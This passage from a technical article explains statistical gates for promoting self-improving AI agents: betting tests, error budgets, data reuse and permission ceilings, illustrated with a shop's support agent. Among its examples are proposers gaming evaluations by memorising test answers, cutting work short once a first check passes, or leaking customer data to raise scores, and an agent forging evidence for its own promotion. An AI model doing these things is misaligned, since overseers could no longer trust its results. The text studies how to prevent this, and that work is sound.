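If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through among 200 candidates is 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 10%. Among 5,000 candidates it is about 92%, and the shop should expect two or three violations.

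| Violations caught | 200 candidates | 800 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 33% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 4% | 22% |

These figures cover only getting past the detector, and a candidate must still pass the performance test before promotion. The shop shouldn't count on that test to remove many violations, because breaking a rule can improve the score. For example, an agent that reads out a customer's full record may well resolve more conversations.

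The same incentive can push the share of candidates that break the rule above 5%. If the proposer learns that revealing more data leads to better scores, and 20% of its candidates come to break the rule, the chance that the same detector misses at least one violation among 200 candidates rises from 10% to 33%. Repeated attempts also raise this chance. If a proposer may revise a rejected candidate three times, as in HarnessEvolve, and every version still breaks the rule, a detector that misses 1% of violations has four chances to miss. If those chances are independent, about 4% of the violating candidates get through instead of 1%. That share could be higher if the proposer learns from the reasons for rejection.

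So a hard rule with a fallible detector needs a cumulative account, just like a test of performance. The shop can charge each candidate it screens with the estimated chance of an undetected violation, here 0.05%, and record the charge in the ledger. As before, if the estimates are right, the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the charges, even if the misses are correlated. If the shop accepts a 1% chance per quarter, it can screen only 20 candidates with this detector. To screen all 200, it would need a detector that catches 99.9% of violations. The shop still rejects any candidate that the detector catches, however much of the 1% remains.

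A detector's catch rate is easier to measure than the rate of harmful promotions, because the shop can plant violations and count how many the detector catches. Showing with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of violations would take about 300 planted violations with no misses, and showing 99.9% would take about 3,000. Planted violations may be easier to spot than the ones a proposer finds, so even a perfect score may somewhat overstate the detector's real catch rate.

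The shop can also limit the damage from a missed violation. If the agent's account can't read payment details, the agent can't expose them even when the privacy classifier fails. Zhang and Zhang's design combines a fallible judge, which decides whether an action fits the user's goal, with a ceiling on the agent's access that applies whatever the judge decides.

### Good candidates lost to the rules

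A stricter detector usually rejects more good candidates too. Of the shop's 200 candidates, 190 comply with the privacy rule. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of those, the shop loses about four. If catching 99.9% of violations means wrongly flagging 15%, the shop loses about 28 compliant candidates to stop ten bad ones, and nearly three quarters of its rejections are mistakes. Staff who see that many false alarms may start approving flagged candidates without checking them, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

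Regression limits can also reject good candidates by chance. Suppose that in each of HarnessEvolve's batches of 40 tasks, the agent has a 50% chance of solving each of eight tasks and always gets the same result on the other 32. An exact copy of the incumbent would then solve at least two fewer tasks than the incumbent on a given batch about 23% of the time. Since the limit covers two earlier batches, it would reject the copy about 40% of the time. It would often reject a modest improvement too.

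OpenETA's gates rejected every candidate in five exploratory studies. Most of the candidates seem to have been poor, so the rejections don't necessarily mean the gates were too strict. In one study, the robot completed 4 of 30 simulated tasks without the candidate lessons and 1 of 30 with them. The replay step is more questionable. In three of the replays, the robot failed both with and without the candidate, so those failures are little evidence of the candidate's quality. The system completed only 8% of tasks of this kind in its main evaluation. If a replay is like any other attempt, a candidate that tripled that rate would still fail a single replay about three times out of four.

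The shop can recover some of these losses without weakening its rules. HarnessEvolve returns the reason for a rejection, and GUARD sometimes makes one attempt to narrow a faulty edit to the cases where it helps. Both save good ideas that came with a fixable fault, but the shop must charge the account again each time a fallible detector screens a new version. A staff member can decide on candidates that a detector flags with low confidence. Exact checks need none of this, because they raise false alarms only when the rule itself is wrong.

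### When fixed rules go out of date

A rule can become wrong when circumstances change. The shop may have set its €50 refund limit when most orders were small, and now that it sells furniture, the limit sends hundreds of reasonable refunds to staff each week. Zhang and Zhang accept this objection and point out that a narrow, permanent grant eventually stops a useful agent from finishing its work, or leads to so many approval requests that people stop reading them. A broad grant avoids both problems but gives later versions of the agent power that nobody meant them to have.

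They propose a fixed ceiling with an adjustable limit below it. The shop could set a ceiling of €100 and an active limit of €50. The loop may lower the active limit at any time, and may raise it towards €100 if the evidence meets conditions the shop has set in advance. Candidate 140, which needs €200, exceeds the ceiling whatever its test results. Only a new decision by the shop can change that.

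The ceiling has to be an amount the shop can afford, because the shop should assume that the agent will at some point pay out the full €100 wherever it can. Zhang and Zhang note that if the agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, such as a record of successful tasks, a manipulated agent can produce it too. The ceiling is then the only firm guarantee. A firm limit below €100 requires evidence from a source the agent doesn't control, such as an independent evaluator or a staff member's signature.

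Old permissions can also become too generous. Suppose the support agent has always drafted refunds for staff to approve, and the shop now lets it pay them directly. The model, code and list of tools haven't changed, but a mistake now costs money. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach to each grant a list of the kinds of change under which it stays valid. Any other change suspends the grant, even if every action the agent requests is still below the ceiling. At the shop, this change would suspend the agent's access to refunds until someone approves it for the new job.

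## Test whether one candidate is better than the current version

A candidate that passes every hard rule may still be no better than the current version. Developers usually run both on a small set of test cases and keep the candidate if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance and describes it as the near-universal rule in self-improving agents. Greedy acceptance often promotes changes that don't help. A test based on betting makes far fewer of these mistakes, but it needs more data to detect small improvements, and it depends on assumptions that a self-improving loop can easily break.

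### Why a higher score isn't enough

Suppose a candidate is no better or worse than the current version, but the support agent's replies vary from run to run. Of the shop's 400 replayed conversations, 68 come out differently for the two versions, and either version is equally likely to do better in each. The candidate then wins more than half of the 68 about 45% of the time, so if all 200 candidates in a quarter were like this, greedy acceptance would promote about 90 of them. A slightly worse candidate, which wins 45% of the conversations where the versions differ, would still pass 17% of the time.

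ZayxShawn measured the problem in small Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) answering school maths questions. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The gate scored every edit on the same 40 questions, and ZayxShawn audited each decision on 120 questions that the gate never used. ZayxShawn counted a promotion as false if the audit found no gain.

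In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. Over five runs with each of the two larger models, greedy acceptance averaged three or more promotions per run. Between 30% and 42% of these were false, and 10% to 33% were harmful. ZayxShawn's own gate, also called PACE, made one promotion per run, which was always the real improvement. It used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Both gates raised the final score by 57 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and PACE's 20-point lead with the 3-billion-parameter model was within the variation between runs.

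In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and random sampling made the agent's answers vary. Greedy acceptance promoted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false according to the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest lost nothing, so most of the edits promoted for it probably had no effect. The audit may overstate the share of false promotions because it turned off the random sampling that the agent used in the loop, so an edit that made sampled answers more reliable could have shown no gain. PACE promoted two edits in nine runs, and the audit figures imply that both were false.

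Gao and colleagues compared the two gates on newer models and harder tasks, including programming. On average, 46% of greedy promotions failed to improve the score, compared with about 1% of PACE's. Yet greedy acceptance finished ahead in four of the six settings, with an average gain of 23.6 points against 22.4 for PACE. The agents started with planted weaknesses, so many real improvements were available. Greedy acceptance promoted 38% to 60% of the improvements it tested, while PACE promoted only 4% to 16%.

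Greedy acceptance might therefore suit a search in a sandbox, but the shop's customers use every intermediate version. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the largest drop from one version to a later one averaged 5 points under greedy acceptance and almost zero under PACE.

One of those falls came from an instruction added in round 17 of a programming run, when the proposer told the agent to finish once its program passed the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, so the greedy gate promoted the edit. When six scores change, a candidate with no advantage would raise at least four of them 34% of the time. On 300 other problems, the average share of tests passed fell from 75% to 67%.

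### The betting test

PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets on the candidate. At the shop it would work like this:

1. The shop fixes the candidate, the incumbent, a stake λ between 0 and 1, and an allowed error rate α.
2. The test starts with a wealth of 1.
3. Both versions handle the same conversation. If both resolve it or both fail, the result is a tie and the wealth stays the same.
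4. If only the candidate resolves it, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only the incumbent does, the multiplier is 1 − λ.
5. The gate promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. If the conversations run out first, the incumbent stays.

After W wins and L losses, the wealth is

(1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L.

Using the same conversations for both versions matters because otherwise the candidate could win by getting easier ones.

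If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins an untied conversation with some probability q of at most one half. The average multiplier is then

q(1 + λ) + (1 − q)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2q − 1) ≤ 1.

The expected wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, which makes the wealth an e-value. A large value is unlikely unless the candidate is better.

At α = 0.05, the gate promotes a candidate when its wealth reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5, seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so promotion takes eight wins. If the candidate also loses once, it needs ten wins. The programming edit above, with four wins and two losses, would have reached only about 1.3 if each counted as a full win or loss.

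When scores are finer than pass or fail, Wu and colleagues multiply the wealth by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, on a scale from −1 to 1. This accounts for the size of each difference, whereas counting wins alone could promote a candidate that gains a little on 60 conversations and loses a lot on 40.

### Why the test can stop early

The shop would like to check the wealth after every conversation and stop when it reaches 20. This gives a bad candidate many chances to get lucky, but a result called Ville's inequality covers all of them together. If the candidate is no better,

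P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the shop stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expectation, which is impossible.

The shop can also give up on a poor candidate early, or collect more data when the result is unclear. Candidate 140, which raises the refund limit, had 40 wins and 28 losses. If the shop chose a stake of 0.2 in advance, the candidate's wealth is 1.2^40 × 0.8^28, or about 2.8. That isn't enough for promotion, but if no hard rule blocks the candidate, the shop can continue from 2.8 with new conversations. If the true win rate is 60%, the shop will need about 97 more untied conversations, or about 570 in total, since 17% of conversations were untied.

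The shop can't set the wealth back to 1 after a bad start. That would be a new test with its own chance of error, which would have to count against the error budget. The 5% bound applies to each candidate separately, so a long run of candidates needs a smaller α for each test.

### Choosing the stake

The stake has no effect on the 5% bound, but it strongly affects how much data a good candidate needs. If the true win rate is p, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

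g = p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ)

per untied conversation, and a good candidate needs roughly ln(1/α)/g of them. For a win rate of 60% and a stake of 0.2, g is 0.0201. With α = 0.05 the test needs about ln 20/0.0201, or 150 untied conversations.

With a stake of 0.5, g is −0.034, and wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per untied conversation. Expected wealth still grows, but only because a few lucky runs reach enormous values. Most runs lose nearly all their wealth, even though the candidate is better.

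| True win rate | Untied conversations, stake 0.2 | Stake 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 149 | Wealth usually shrinks |
| 70% | 49 | 39 |
| 80% | 30 | 16 |
| 90% | 21 | 10 |
| 100% | 17 | 8 |

The best stake for a known win rate p is 2p − 1, which is 0.2 at a 60% win rate. A stake of 0.5 only works for win rates above about 63%. This is probably one reason PACE missed so many improvements in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it used a stake of 0.5 and had at most 40 cases per candidate.

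The same problem affected the simulations in which Wu and colleagues' error budget blocked many small gains. The simulations used a stake of 0.2, and a candidate with a gain of 0.10 won 55% of the time, which makes g slightly negative. Even at an error rate of 5%, the test found such a candidate only 29% of the time within 512 observations. A smaller stake would have helped, but the strict error rates and limited data also contributed to the missed gains.

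Since the shop doesn't know the win rate in advance, it can divide the starting wealth among several stakes and add up the results. The total is still a valid e-value if the shop fixes the shares beforehand. Wu and colleagues used equal shares at stakes of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in a different experiment. Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, uses the same four stakes. If any bet multiplies its share by 80, the total reaches 20 whatever happens to the others. The shop can't run all four separately and report only the best, because that would give a bad candidate four chances to pass.

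### Fixing the sample size instead

In a fixed-sample test, the evaluator chooses how many conversations to use before starting and looks at the result once. The earlier calculation for candidate 140 was a test of this kind. It gave a 9% chance that a candidate with no advantage would do at least as well, so candidate 140 fails at the 5% level.

A fixed test is efficient if the shop guesses the right size for it. To have an 80% chance of promoting a candidate that wins 60% of untied conversations, the fixed test needs about 160 untied conversations. The betting test with a stake of 0.2 has to allow for about 220, though it usually stops sooner. If the candidate's true win rate is 90%, the betting test needs only about 21, while the fixed test still uses all 160.

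The shop must not extend a fixed test when the result is close. If it kept adding conversations and repeating the 5% test for long enough, a candidate with no effect would eventually pass. The betting test avoids this problem, which is a good reason to choose it for a loop that runs unattended.

Wu and colleagues used a fixed test in a loop that trained an image classifier. In each round, they trained three copies of the current version with different learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model, and picked one as the candidate using development images. They fixed the candidate, the error rate and a sample of 25,000 images before testing.

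- In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 images and the incumbent alone on 954. The gate promoted the candidate.
- In the second round, the candidate scored 0.43 points above the incumbent on the development images. On the confirmation sample, it won 401 images and lost 405, so the gate rejected it.

On 12,804 other images, the promoted candidate gained 12 points and the rejected one gained 0.04. Greedy acceptance on the development images would have promoted both. Confirmation took about half a minute per candidate, compared with more than four hours for all the training, so testing less would have saved little time.

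Collecting extra evidence isn't always worthwhile. In Wu and colleagues' numerical-integration experiment, the gate with a betting test and an error budget prevented the harmful promotions at the looser tolerance, but it used about nine times as many paired evaluations as simple screening. At the tighter tolerance, there were no harmful promotions to prevent, and the gate used three times as many evaluations to reach the same final score.

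### "Better" and "not much worse"

The tests so far are superiority tests, which assess the evidence that the candidate is better. A noninferiority test assesses the evidence that it isn't worse by more than a margin ε, which the shop chooses in advance. This is useful when a change has some other benefit. For example, if a candidate halves the cost of each conversation, the shop may accept a resolution rate up to one percentage point lower.

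TRUST uses a betting test for noninferiority. For pass-or-fail results, let Y be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the candidate is worse by at least ε, the average of Y is at most b = (1 − ε)/2. After each conversation, the test multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(Y − b)/b.

With no margin, b is 0.5 and the test is the same as before. With a ten-point margin, b is 0.45 and a tie becomes evidence for the candidate, because a candidate ten points worse should lose more often. The test therefore can't drop ties. At a stake of 0.5 and α = 0.05, an exact copy of the incumbent that tied every conversation would pass after 56 conversations.

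The margin matters a great deal for candidate 140, which had 40 wins, 28 losses and 332 ties. At a stake of 0.2, its final wealth would be:

| Margin | Wealth | Promoted at 20? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | No |
| 1 point | 6.4 | No |
| 3 points | 33 | Yes |
| 10 points | About 18,000 | Yes |

The evidence is the same in every row, so a shop that picked the margin after seeing the results could justify almost any decision. The ten-point result also doesn't show that candidate 140 helps anyone.

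Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with different margins on questions that required combining information from several Wikipedia articles. With no margin, TRUST promoted nothing in five runs because 40 cases per candidate provided too little evidence. The average gain was 4.9 points with a five-point margin and 11.6 with a ten-point margin. With a fifteen-point margin, the average gain was still 11.6, but 58% of promotions brought no improvement, and the largest fall rose on average from 0.02 to 5.3 points.

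This is a reasonable argument for allowing a margin when data are scarce, although TRUST averaged only about one point above greedy acceptance across all six settings. The shop should use a superiority test for changes whose only purpose is to resolve more conversations. Where it allows a margin, it should require separate evidence of the change's other benefit and limit the accumulated losses.

### Reusing the test data

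Ville's inequality assumes that a candidate with no real advantage wins at most half of the untied conversations. This assumption can fail if the proposer has learned from those conversations. Statisticians call the general problem adaptive data analysis, where earlier results on a dataset influence what someone tests on it next.

Gao and colleagues tested a greedy gate that used the same 20 questions to suggest changes and to check them. The average score on those questions rose by 24 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5 points after the first round, and by round ten the score was 2 points below where it started. One proposed change stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album in the agent's memory, along with its correct answer, which is the kind of leakage that HarnessEvolve's gate agent looks for. A betting test on the same 20 questions would have counted the memorised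 answer as a real win.

PACE also reuses its 40 problems. ZayxShawn limits the guarantee to each candidate given its own evaluation, and leaves the effect of reuse across the loop to be checked by experiment. The paper argues that testing each candidate at level α stops the errors from compounding. That is true only if each test's error rate stays at or below α, and reusing the problems can push it higher.

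TRUST tries to correct for reuse. Each round, it draws up to 40 cases from a pool of 200 and then returns them. Let ζ be the chance that the next case is one it has used before. The gate raises the boundary b to

b + ζβ,

so the candidate needs better results when reuse is likely. If the loop uses all 40 cases every round, about 89% of the pool is no longer fresh after ten rounds, and the correction applies almost in full.

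The correction assumes that, for a candidate that is worse by the margin or more, Y averages at most b + β on a reused case. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, which allows reuse to inflate the apparent advantage of a candidate right at the margin by up to two percentage points. That allowance may be too small. In the run with 20 questions, the gap between the reused and the other questions reached almost 27 points, or nearly three points a round if it grew evenly over ten rounds. That run used its data more heavily than TRUST does, so it doesn't show that 0.01 is too low for TRUST.

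The paper doesn't give a method for finding the right β from the data. In its experiments, 23% of promotions were not improvements when no correction was used, compared with 10% at β = 0.01 and none at β = 0.03. The average gain fell from 11.6 points at β = 0.01 to 7.1 at β = 0.03. Each figure comes from five runs and the results vary a lot, so they are better evidence for using some correction than for any particular β.

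Wu and colleagues instead allow images to be reused. In their experiment, they fixed each candidate and then drew a new random sample from the same pool of 49,968 images. They prove that the test remains valid even if some images have appeared before, provided the claim is only about accuracy on that pool. An agent that has memorised the pool is more accurate on it, so it could pass a valid test and be promoted even if it is worse for new customers.

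The shop's best protection is confirmation data that the proposer has never influenced or learned from. ZayxShawn objects that agents rarely have a steady supply of fresh labelled data. The shop has 90,000 conversations a quarter, though someone still has to judge which ones each version resolves. Finding a candidate with a 60% win rate takes about 880 conversations, so the shop has enough for roughly 100 such tests, or half the candidates. It could screen candidates on older conversations and use fresh ones only for the most promising. Once the proposer has read the results from a set of conversations, the shop should use that set only for development.

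### Testing one thing and promoting another

A test result applies only to what the shop tested. Wu and colleagues distinguish a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a trained model, from the training procedure that produced it. The shop can test a checkpoint by running that exact model on new conversations. To test a procedure, it has to train several models with different random seeds and compare them with models from the old procedure.

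Suppose the shop retrains a small model that decides which conversations go to staff. A new training procedure produces models that are two points better than the current one on average, with a standard deviation of three points. If the variation is roughly normal, about one in four of the new models is worse than the current one. A successful test of the procedure therefore doesn't justify promoting whichever model it produces next, and a good result for one model doesn't show that next month's training run will be as good.

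Wu and colleagues avoided this mistake in the image experiment by testing a checkpoint and confirming that the next round started from that same checkpoint. The shop can do the same by recording a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, for everything the agent uses. If someone updates the language model or a tool after the test, the hash no longer matches and the shop has to test again.

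### Changes that alter their own test data

Promoting a candidate can also change which customers the agent deals with. If candidate 140 pays refunds of up to €200 without approval, word may spread, and more people may ask for refunds they aren't owed. The replayed conversations date from when the limit was €50, so few of them contain such requests, and a test that is valid for past customers could still be wrong about future ones.

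*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes the same difficulty in medicine. Patients and clinical practice change, and doctors may come to trust or distrust a program after using it. Earlier methods for approving a series of updates controlled the overall error rate only if the data came from the same distribution throughout, which Feng considers unlikely over long periods. Feng instead assumes a limit on how fast the data can change and lets the program decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty. The average loss then stays within that penalty plus a small margin.

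Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adds a correction to the test itself. SEA, the system in the paper, runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain that remains valid after repeated checks. It promotes the candidate when

lower bound on the gain − s × W ≥ −tolerance.

W measures how far apart the two versions' score distributions are. For pass-or-fail scores, it is the difference between the two pass rates. The sensitivity s measures how strongly a change to the agent shifts the data the agent will receive later.

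For candidate 140, W is 3 points, so if s is 0.5, the correction subtracts 1.5 points. Suppose a larger test found the same pass rates and a lower bound of 1 point on the gain. The corrected lower bound would be −0.5 points, and the gate would promote the candidate only if the tolerance were at least 0.5 points.

The correction has two weaknesses. W is always at least as large as the observed gain, so if s is 1 or more, the corrected value can't be above zero however good the candidate is. W is also based only on scores from the test tasks, which may be a poor guide to how future customers will behave. For example, if a candidate attracted fraudulent requests but didn't change any score on the replayed conversations, W would be zero.

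Sengupta sets s by hand and acknowledges that there is no way to estimate it during a run with a guarantee on the estimate. SEA also widens the bound when the incumbent's scores show a trend over time, but its method was designed for changes that the agent doesn't cause. Sengupta states that the parts of the gate rest on published results, but that the combination has not been proved safe in a closed loop. Wu and colleagues warn that dividing time into periods, each with its own error budget, doesn't solve the problem of changing data.

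There is little practical evidence for the gate either. Sengupta left it out of the full system's live coding runs because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for all the other scheduled parts together. In a separate run with only the gate turned on, the gate accepted no changes and the agent solved 36 of 52 software-repair tasks. A control run with every algorithm off solved 29.

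Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, because the agent had the same configuration in both runs. A greedy gate comparing the two results would have measured a 13-percentage-point gain and promoted a change that had no effect. The full system's gain over the same control, also from a single run, was five tasks.

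## Divide the allowed error among successive tests

A 5% error rate for each test still allows about five false promotions in 100 tests of useless candidates. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; revised as *Statistical Gödel Machines*) instead gives the whole run a single error budget, which is the total chance of a false promotion that the team will accept. Each test uses up part of this budget. The method limits the risk of the whole run but needs more evidence for each candidate, and researchers disagree about whether the extra protection justifies that requirement.

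### Why the total stays within the budget

Call the error budget δ and the part of it that the shop spends on test k α_k. Let F_k be the event that test k leads to a false promotion. The method has two conditions:

1. Whatever happened earlier in the run, the chance of F_k is at most α_k.
2. However the run unfolds, α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … is at most δ.

The chance of at least one false promotion is then at most δ, even if the run never ends. The proof takes three lines:

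P(at least one F_k) ≤ P(F_1) + P(F_2) + …

= E[P(F_1 | history)] + E[P(F_2 | history)] + …

≤ E[α_1 + α_2 + …] ≤ δ.

The first line holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The second line writes the chance of each mistake as an average over the possible histories before it. The third line applies the two conditions.

The argument doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so the proposer can learn from earlier results. The shop can also use those results to choose α_k, for example by giving a promising candidate a larger share of the allowed error, as long as it sets α_k before the test begins. The sum in the first line is also the expected number of false promotions, so δ limits that expected number too.

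Wu and colleagues also conclude that, with a 5% budget, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement and the agent's true score therefore never falls. This assumes that the shop uses the same score throughout and installs exactly the version it tested.

The betting test meets the first condition if the wealth starts at 1 for each candidate and the gate promotes a candidate only when the wealth reaches 1/α_k. The algorithm in the October 2025 version set the wealth to 1 only once, at the start of the run. A strong first candidate could therefore push the wealth far above the threshold, and the gate would promote the next candidate even if it did slightly worse than the incumbent. The revised version starts each test with the wealth at 1.

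### Every test the shop opens has a cost

The shop should record α_k in the ledger when it opens test k, before it sees any results. The full α_k counts against the budget even if the test rejects the candidate, because the test carried a chance of a mistake whatever its outcome. If the shop restored α_k to the budget after each rejection, it could test one useless candidate after another at 5% and use none of the budget until one passed. After 45 candidates, the chance that at least one had passed could be as high as 90%, while the ledger would show at most 5% for each promotion.

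An interrupted test uses the same share of the allowed error as a completed one. Say the evaluation server fails after 300 conversations, when the candidate's wealth has dropped to 0.2. The shop can continue from 0.2 when the server is back, without using any more of the allowed error. If it has lost the results and has to start from 1, it is starting a new test, which needs its own share. Otherwise, anyone able to interrupt the server could cancel the tests that were going badly. Testing the same candidate again on new conversations also needs a new share, because the candidate gets a second chance to pass by luck.

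Restarting the loop must not reset the count of tests or the amount of error budget used. If the shop restarted every Monday with a new 5% budget, it would have thirteen budgets a quarter. If each carried an independent 5% chance of a false promotion, the chance of at least one would be 49%. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the budget without a separate argument doesn't preserve the original guarantee. The ledger therefore has to be kept outside the process that restarts. Sengupta's system, SEA, records each round's decision and the error budget used, so an auditor can reconstruct the total.

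Screening uses none of the allowed error as long as it uses separate data and a candidate can't be promoted without a confirmation test. If the shop screens 200 candidates on old conversations and runs confirmation tests on only 40, only those 40 tests count against the allowed error. In the October version, Wu and colleagues named this approach confirm-triggered harmonic spending and claimed that it detected improvements better than a schedule that counts every round. In their demonstration, they added an artificial gain of four percentage points to each candidate at confirmation. The run with the new schedule promoted a candidate in round 1, while the run with the old one had no confirmation test until round 3 and promoted nothing. But both schedules give a test in round 1 the same error level, so the early promotion came from which candidates passed the screen. In the revised version,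 they call the schedule optional and claim no general advantage for it.

### Three ways to divide 5%

The simplest schedule divides the budget equally among 100 tests. Two others give each test less than the one before, so that the total stays within 5% however many tests the shop runs.

| Test | δ/100 | δ/[k(k + 1)] | 6δ/(π²k²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| k = 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 0.00030 |
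| k = 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0000050 | 0.0000030 |
| Budget spent after 10 tests | 10% | 91% | 94% |

Under δ/[k(k + 1)], the shop has used δ × n/(n + 1) after n tests, which approaches δ but never reaches it. The third schedule works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6.

Only the equal split requires a team to know the number of tests in advance, although ZayxShawn raises this objection to this kind of correction in general. The other two splits have the drawback of using most of the budget early. With a cap of 100 tests, the equal split allows more error per test than δ/[k(k + 1)] from the tenth test onwards. A team that can commit to that cap should therefore use the equal split unless it expects the best candidates to come early, as they might with a new agent that has obvious faults.

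### What a stricter level costs in evidence

At the tenth test under δ/[k(k + 1)], α is 0.05/110, or about 0.00045. The betting test then promotes a candidate when its wealth reaches 2,200 instead of 20. With a stake of 0.5, that takes 19 straight wins instead of 8. With a stake of 0.2, a candidate that wins 60% of untied conversations needs about 380 untied conversations instead of 150.

| Test | Wealth needed | Straight wins, stake 0.5 | Untied conversations at a 60% win rate, stake 0.2 |
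|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 5% test | 20 | 8 | 149 |
| k = 1 | 40 | 10 | 183 |
| k = 10 | 2,200 | 19 | 382 |
| k = 100 | 202,000 | 31 | 607 |

The amount of data needed rises slowly because wealth grows by multiplication. At the tenth test, the allowed error is 5% divided by 110, but the candidate needs only 2.6 times as much data as at the 5% level. With a stake of 0.5, a candidate that wins 90% of untied conversations needs about 26 of them, compared with 10 at the 5% level.

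Since 17% of the shop's conversations are untied, getting 382 untied conversations takes about 2,250 in total. With each test at a separate 5% level, the shop had enough fresh conversations each quarter for about 100 tests of candidates with a 60% win rate. Dividing a 5% budget equally among all the tests reduces that number to about 45. If the shop can't collect more data for each candidate, it will miss more real improvements, especially late in a run under a decreasing schedule.

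### The Statistical Gödel Machine's experiments

Two of the revised paper's experiments compare a shared budget with separate 5% tests. In the numerical-integration experiment, the loop chose how finely to divide an interval when estimating an integral. It had seven settings to choose from and moved one or two steps at a time. Wu and colleagues got these results at the looser error tolerance:

| Gate | Runs with a false promotion | Problems solved at the end | Paired evaluations per run |
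|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% tests | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Shared 5% budget | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| No promotions at all | None | 47.2% | 0 |

Zero false promotions in 2,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.19%. Confirmation testing clearly helped, but the shared budget gave no measurable improvement over separate tests and needed 8% more evaluations. At the tighter tolerance, the shared budget used 1,021 evaluations per run, compared with 859 for separate tests, and finished with the same score.

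The simulated loops give a better comparison because many of their candidates had no effect. At the start of a run, a candidate had a 25% chance of a strong gain, a 20% chance of a gain of 0.05, a 30% chance of no effect and a 25% chance of a loss of 0.10. In two of the four settings, strong gains became more likely as the score rose. Both gates screened each candidate on four observations, then checked its wealth after 32, 128 and 512 more observations.

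| Strong gain | More likely as score rises? | Runs with a false promotion: separate / shared | Final score: separate / shared | Observations: separate / shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 3.95% / 0.15% | 1.30 / 1.25 | 5,960 / 7,135 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 3.35% / 0.20% | 1.85 / 1.77 | 5,969 / 7,689 |
| 0.10 | No | 3.95% / 0.15% | 0.121 / 0.031 | 6,524 / 6,737 |
| 0.10 | Yes | 3.90% / 0.15% | 0.126 / 0.031 | 6,554 / 6,750 |

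The shared budget made false promotions rarer in every setting, though mostly by blocking changes that had no effect. It also always finished with a lower score and used more data.

Separate tests led to surprisingly few false promotions here. Forty rounds at 5% each could in principle produce two per run, yet fewer than one run in 25 had any. One reason is that few useless candidates were tested. A run proposed about twelve candidates with no effect, and the screen passed 31% of them, so the gate tested fewer than four. The share of runs with a false promotion implies that each of those tests erred only about 1% of the time, probably because the gate checked the wealth just three times and stopped at 512 observations. At that rate, a loop that tested 100 useless candidates would have about a 63% chance of at least one false promotion.

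The shared budget was also much stricter in practice than its stated limit. It allowed a 5% chance of a false promotion per run, but the observed rate was 0.2% or less. A team willing to accept an actual rate of 5% could use a larger δ and recover some of the lost improvements.

Wu and colleagues also used the budget in their image-classifier experiment on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They set a maximum of two confirmation tests in advance and assigned them significance levels of 0.025 and 0.0083. The gate promoted the first candidate and rejected the second, and the run used 3.3 percentage points of its 5% budget. A candidate with no real advantage would match the first one's lead about twice in 10^427 attempts, so any reasonable schedule would have promoted it. The second would also have failed a separate test at the 5% level. The experiment shows that the procedure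 works with real training, but it can't show that a shared budget leads to better decisions.

The revision no longer counts some of the gains claimed in the October 2025 version as certified. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the October version reported that a smaller batch size had raised accuracy from 85.5% to 87.9% and that the gate had certified the gain. The revision reports average gains of 2.35 points over 25 paired training runs and 2.22 over 30, but the lower bounds on both are negative. It also does not count a reported gain on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the October version reported a gain of 5.51 points. The revision attributes that figure to a different baseline comparison and reports a gain of 1.54 points for the matched pairs.

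Gains this small are hard to certify with so few training runs. One of the October gates used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the true average from the observed average, the sample size and the range of possible values. If differences in accuracy can lie between −100 and 100 points, the bound from 30 pairs at a 10% error rate is about 39 points below the observed average. A gain of a few points can pass only if the evaluator can justify a much narrower range.

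### Budgets that allow more as promotions accumulate

A team that limits the share of promotions that are false, rather than the chance of making any false promotion, can allow a productive loop more error. Statisticians do this with alpha-investing, a procedure that starts with an error allowance, uses up some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. In a self-improving loop, the discoveries are promotions.

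TRUST, the gate by Gao and colleagues, uses a related rule. It never adds to the budget, but each promotion makes later tests cheaper. Let q be the limit on the false evolution rate, B the part of q still unspent, R the number of promotions so far, and ρ the fraction of B that the gate is willing to spend on the next test. Then

test level α = min(α_max, ρ × B × (R + 1)),

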